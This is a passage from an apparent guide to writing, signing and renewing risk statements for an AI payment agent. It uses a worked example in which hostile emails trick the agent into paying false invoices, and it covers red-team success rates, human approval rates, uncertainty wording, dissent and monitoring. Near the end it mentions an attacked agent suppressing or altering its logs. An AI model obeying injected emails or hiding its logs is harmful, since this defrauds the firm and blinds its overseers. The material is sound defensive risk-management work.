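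To judge whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, the firm must consider each safeguard it has not adopted. Raising the employees' catch rate from 90% to 95% would reduce the expected loss by $19,000 a year. If this required a second approver at $25,000 a year, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the cost would not be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so a firm using this standard should probably pay it. The firm could refuse if the approver cost $200,000 a year. Restricting unattended payments to bank accounts that staff have already verified would probably cost much less than a second approver and prevent more fraud. Without that restriction, the agent would fail this standard even if its expected loss was within the firm's limit.

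The agent meets the expected-loss standard only if human approval works about as well as the firm hopes. Willison describes a study, published by Anthropic in support of auto mode, that gives reason to doubt this. In it, 1,053 paid testers approved or refused a coding agent's actions. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. If the firm's employees caught false payments at that rate, informed attackers would cost it about $330,000 a year instead of $38,000. Finance staff who check a few payments a day should do better than testers who face a stream of technical requests, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that people do this badly. But the gap between 13.6% and 88% is large enough that the firm should test its own staff before relying on them.

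Bounded damage is the most promising standard for this agent, but the $50,000 limit on each payment doesn't meet it because an attacker can obtain many payments. The firm could also limit the total. The payment service would hold any unattended payment that brought the sum of unconfirmed payments above $50,000, and an employee would confirm each payment by phoning the supplier on a number already on file. No genuine supplier would confirm a false payment, so every stolen payment would stay in the total. Even if every hostile email worked, thieves could take at most $50,000 in the year, provided the firm didn't reset the total after a theft.

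This limit would keep the stolen money within both of the firm's criteria unless thieves took the full $50,000 every year, though legal claims could still add to the loss. It would also fail more safely than advance approval. If employees were too busy to make the calls, the agent would stop paying invoices, whereas a busy approver might let false payments through. But an employee who marked payments as confirmed without phoning anyone would restore the allowance, which another thief could then use, so the firm would still have to check that employees were making the calls.

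## Writing, signing and renewing the statement

The payment agent's firm now has test results, an estimate of yearly loss and several ways to reduce it. Someone has to put these in front of the finance director, who will decide whether to run the agent and may have five minutes to read about it. The details can go in an annex, but the statement itself needs ten parts:

| Part | What to write |
|---|---|
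| Scenario | Who would attack, how, and what the organisation would lose |
| System tested | The version, its tools and permissions, and which safeguards were on |
| Testing effort | How many attempts the testers made, and which kinds of attack nobody tried |
| Frequency and harm | How many successful attacks to expect in a year and what they would cost, as ranges |
| Key assumption | The estimate most likely to change the decision if it is wrong |
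| Criterion | The limit set before the test, and whether the system meets it |
| Options | What else the organisation could do, and what each option would cost |
| Owner | The person who accepts the risk |
| Expiry date | The day the acceptance ends unless the owner renews it |
| Reopening events | Changes that require a new decision before that day |

The statement can easily leave out attacks nobody tried, because a red team naturally reports what it did. *AI security testing*, a guide from OWASP's AI Exchange project, treats untested attacks as findings. It also recommends testing with the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions as the live system. If the tested system differs from the live one, the writer should list the differences beside the version number.

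### The payment agent's statement

This statement has fewer than 200 words. The version number, owner and expiry date are invented, like the rest of the example.

> **Payment agent: risk of false payments**
>
> A criminal's email could make the agent pay a false invoice of up to $50,000. Testers made 2,000 attempts on version 4.2, with the payment limit but no human approval, and ten succeeded. They did not test attackers who adapt. We expect 10 attackers a year. Without approval, an average of 0.4 to 9.5 of them could succeed, costing $17,000 to $380,000. The higher figures apply if attackers know which email works best. If staff approve every payment and catch 80% to 95% of false ones, the $380,000 falls to between $19,000 and $76,000. Our limits are an average loss of $50,000 a year and a 10% chance of losing over $100,000. Without approval, losses could exceed both limits. To meet both,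 staff must catch at least about 88% of false payments, and we have not tested whether they do. We recommend accepting the risk only if a blind test shows that they do. Otherwise, we recommend either paying only verified accounts, which delays payments to new suppliers, or adding a second approver for $25,000 a year, and then retesting. The finance director owns this risk. This statement expires on June 30, 2027, and should be reopened after an incident, a published attack, a revised benchmark, or a change to the model, tools or permissions.

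In a blind test, someone mixes false invoices with real ones and doesn't tell the staff which are which. By the rule of three, if staff caught all 25 false invoices, the firm could be 95% confident that the true catch rate was above 88%. If they missed one, the test would need about 40 false invoices to support the same conclusion.

The false invoices also have to be as convincing as those a criminal would send. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing whether urgency, confusion or fatigue can get a bad request past reviewers who would normally refuse it. For the payment agent, some of the false invoices should therefore arrive on the busiest day of the month, marked as overdue.

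### Three bad versions

The firm could also have written any of these, and each could be true:

| Statement | Wrong decision it invites |
|---|---|
| "0.5% attack success rate" | Running the agent without human approval, because a loss seems to have a one-in-200 chance |
| "Medium risk" | Accepting the risk out of habit, because the firm has accepted other medium risks |
| "No critical findings" | Cancelling the approval test or raising the payment limit, because the agent seems to have passed |

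The first version gives the chance per attempt, not per year. Even uninformed attackers have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once in a year.

Two managers can agree that a risk is "medium" and still have different ideas of how great the danger is. Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, describe research showing that people take a "slight chance" of rain to mean a higher probability in London than in Madrid, because they know that London is wetter. Similarly, a manager who deals with fraud every week may take "medium" to mean a much higher probability than a manager who has never seen a case.

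A statement of "no critical findings", like Anthropic's about Fable 5.1, can be true even if the red team found problems one grade below critical. It can also be true if the team spent an afternoon testing the agent and found nothing.

### How readers interpret uncertainty

Defining the words does not fully solve this problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, officially defines its probability phrases, with "very likely" meaning more than 90% and "very unlikely" less than 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probability each sentence was meant to convey. One group saw only the sentences, and a second could also look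 up the official definitions. A third saw the official numerical range beside each phrase, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. When the text contained no numbers, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, more than three times the official maximum. One of the three sentences with that phrase contained a double negative, which may have confused some people. Letting volunteers look up the definitions helped only slightly. Putting numerical ranges in the text helped more, reducing the share of estimates outside the official meaning from 53% to 41% and the median for "very unlikely" to 17%. Anthropic's August risk report called severe, unnoticed misalignment "very unlikely" without giving a number, so its readers may have interpreted the phrase just as differently.

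*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, extended the work to 24 countries and 17 languages. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most people read "very likely" as around 70%, and adding numbers doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme phrases. But Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for SciDev.Net that even when people were shown the numbers, only 40% gave percentages that matched the definitions. Budescu told them that some people may have been unable to set aside their own opinion of how likely the events were. An executive who thinks fraud against AI agents is far-fetched could discount a red team's estimate in the same way.

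Writers sometimes leave out ranges because they fear looking unsure. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some saw the figure alone, some saw it with a minimum and a maximum, and some saw it with a sentence warning that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". These were their average ratings on a seven-point scale:

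| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The difference between the first two rows could be chance. Across the four online experiments combined, a range reduced trust in the number slightly, but a verbal warning reduced it more than three times as much. Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect on trust, apparently because readers didn't notice that it signalled uncertainty.

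In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers on the BBC News website each saw one of three versions of a real article about unemployment. Those who saw the estimated rate of 3.9% with a range, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", considered it less certain than those who saw 3.9% alone, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much.

None of these experiments tested executives reading about security, and van der Bles and colleagues studied facts about the past and present, not forecasts. People may react differently to an uncertain prediction, especially one they have to sign. Still, the results support some fairly cheap rules for the writer:

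- **Put a range beside a probability word every time it appears.** A table of definitions in an annex is not enough.
- **Give the range instead of a general warning.** "Between $19,000 and $76,000" is better than "losses could be higher than expected".
- **Make the range as narrow as the evidence allows.** Budescu (2016) gave the IPCC similar advice, and in the 2009 experiment people who saw narrower ranges interpreted the phrases more precisely.
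- **Compare the range with the limit.** In one of van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, doubling or halving a range barely changed how uncertain people thought the figure was, perhaps because they had nothing to compare it with.
- **Define the event before giving its probability.** "A completed false payment" is clearer than "a security incident".

Budescu, Broomell and Por also recommend explaining where the uncertainty comes from and whether more research could reduce it. For the payment agent, that means telling the finance director that testing the staff would narrow the range.

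### Who may sign

NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), written mainly for US federal agencies, gives this decision to one senior manager, the authorizing official. Other people can gather the evidence and prepare the documents, but the official cannot delegate the decision or the signature. Authorizing officials usually control the budget for the system or run the operations that depend on it. NIST requires them to be senior enough to understand the risk and accept it on the organisation's behalf.

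For the payment agent, the finance director is a sensible choice because they would have to explain the loss and can shut the agent down. The head of the red team knows more about the attacks but has no authority over the firm's money. The manager who built the agent would be a poor choice if a successful launch helped their career while the losses fell on another department.

NIST's model leaves some of this conflict of interest in place, because the person who runs a business operation may also be its authorizing official. The official also decides how independent the assessors must be. As a partial check, NIST has the official consult a senior risk manager before deciding. A firm could strengthen this check by letting someone other than the official choose the testers.

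The official can approve the system or refuse. If the system is already running, a refusal stops all activity. An approval comes with conditions, an end date and a list of events that may trigger a review. The conditions can be strict. For example, the finance director could let the agent pay only ten long-standing suppliers for 60 days while the firm tests its approval step. The official can also withdraw an approval if someone breaks the conditions or the monitoring lapses. If staff stopped checking payments, the finance director could withdraw approval at once, even if nothing had been stolen.

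NIST allows an organisation to drop the end date if its monitoring can support continuous review. This seems less suitable for an AI agent than for a system whose weaknesses show up in its logs, because monitoring can't reveal an attack that someone has invented but not yet used. With a fixed date, someone at least has to ask for new evidence. Six months is a reasonable maximum for the payment agent, given that Anthropic released a successor to Claude Fable 5.1 within about two months.

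### When people disagree

Testers, product managers and the person signing may disagree about a fact, an estimate or the decision itself. A factual dispute, such as whether a payment went through, is the easiest to settle, because someone can check the log or repeat the test. A product manager who thinks a finding is unfair should be able to attach a reply but not edit the finding. NIST applies a similar rule after repairs, when assessors add the new results to their report and leave the original ones unchanged.

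Estimates are harder to settle. Suppose the red team expects all ten attackers to know about scenario A, while the product manager expects only one to. Without any human approval, the agent would be right at the firm's limit on the product manager's estimate, but would lose $380,000 a year on the red team's. Averaging the two would produce a figure that neither side believes. The writer should give both results and explain what evidence would favour one over the other, such as a copy of the email turning up on a criminal forum.

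If they still disagree, the owner decides, and the objectors should be able to record their reasons. NIST has the official include the senior risk manager's input with the decision, but a tester may also need a way to object. The US space agency NASA has a procedure for this. Its *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone believes is against the agency's interests and important enough for higher management to review promptly. The dissent can go up to NASA's head, and the person raising it should face no retribution.

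The procedure is for serious objections. An earlier guide, NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, requires a sound rationale, an issue important enough for higher management, and a specific request to have the dissent recorded and resolved. It excludes objections such as "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it." A firm could apply the same test: a tester who would have preferred a different safeguard can mention it in the report, but one who believes the finance director is about to accept a risk outside the firm's limits should be able to take the matter to the chief executive before the agent goes live.

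The finance director can also reject the recommendation. The director can refuse a risk that meets the limits without any special procedure, but whoever set the limits should have to change them before the director can accept a risk that doesn't meet them.

### Events that reopen the decision

NIST has organisations define in advance which events trigger a review. Its examples include new information about threats, significant changes to the system and a change of authorizing official. For an AI system, the list should include at least these:

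| Event | Why it matters | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or configuration | Success rates can rise or fall sharply | Repeat the red team's test |
| New tool or permission | A successful attack can do more damage | Rewrite the scenario and the loss estimate |
| Published jailbreak or prompt injection | More attackers know something that works | Try it on the system within days |
| Incident or near miss | The estimates of frequency or safeguards may be wrong | Pause if necessary, then recalculate |
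| Revised benchmark | A figure in the statement may be out of date | Replace the figure and check the conclusion |

Configuration changes are the easiest to miss. Claude Opus 5 kept its name when Anthropic began passing some requests to an older model, and NIST warns that changes made by outside providers can be difficult to detect. The firm could ask its supplier to announce such changes and send the agent the same 50 scenario A emails every week in a test environment. Seven of the 50 succeeded originally, so if 20 succeeded one week, something would almost certainly have changed.

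A new permission can change the risk even if the model stays the same. If the firm let the agent update suppliers' bank details, an attacker could redirect genuine payments as well as request false ones. An employee checking whether the firm owed the money would approve the redirected payments, so the 88% target would no longer apply.

A revised benchmark directly affects a risk statement only if the statement used that benchmark. The payment agent's estimates come from the firm's own test, so a new benchmark score would be a reason to check them but not necessarily to change them.

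When a firm reopens a decision, NIST advises reassessing only the affected safeguards and reusing earlier results where possible. A firm whose supplier updates its model every few weeks would soon start ignoring its own list if every update required a full reassessment. One named person should check each event and decide whether the statement still holds.

A new finance director should reopen the decision too, because the predecessor's signature doesn't show that the new director understands the risk. Under NIST's model, a new authorizing official reviews the existing documents and either signs, taking over responsibility for the risk, or sets new conditions.

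### What to monitor between reviews

The payment agent's statement depends on several estimates that the firm can check while the agent is running:

- **Attack campaigns.** The firm expects ten a year. If it saw ten in the first six months, the estimate would probably be too low, because a true average of ten a year would produce that many only about 3% of the time. With 20 informed campaigns a year, staff would have to catch about 94% of false payments, not 88%.
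- **Rejected payment orders.** An order that the payment service blocks may mean that an attack has already got past the model.
- **Staff approvals.** A few false invoices each month would show whether the catch rate was falling. The time staff spend on each approval is a useful early warning, since someone who approves 40 payments in two minutes probably isn't reading them.
- **Time to detection.** OWASP AI Exchange takes the speed of the response into account when deciding whether to accept a risk. The firm should measure how long staff take to notice a false payment and block the sender.
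- **Completed payments.** A successful theft can look like an ordinary payment in the log. Comparing payments with suppliers' own records each month would help to find thefts that nobody noticed.

OWASP AI Exchange also recommends checking that an agent under attack can't suppress or alter its logs. If it can, a month with no logged incidents may only mean that an attacker hid the evidence.

Monitoring can't replace further red teaming, and the new tests have to include new attacks. Suppose the supplier trains the model to ignore the emails from scenarios A and B, and the red team repeats its original test. All 2,000 attempts might now fail, but this would show only that the model resists 40 scenarios the firm already knew about. An executive could easily conclude from the result that the problem was solved.

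Repeated use makes a fixed test less informative. Each time the developers repair the failures it finds, the score improves, even if the agent resists other attacks no better than before. Buying a testing tool may not solve this. OWASP AI Exchange notes that such tools often rely on published attacks and won't necessarily protect against new ones. It recommends updating the selection of attacks as the state of the art changes.

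The old attacks are still useful for checking that a repaired weakness hasn't returned. Majumdar and colleagues add that an organisation should verify that its fixes don't cause new problems, so the firm should also test that the agent still pays genuine invoices. But it should reserve part of every red-team budget for attacks nobody has tried on the agent, and preferably give this work to testers who were not involved in the last round. It should hide some of these new attacks from the people who build the defences. The next statement should give the results for old and new attacks separately. If none of the old attacks work but 3% of the new ones do, the 3% is the better guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.
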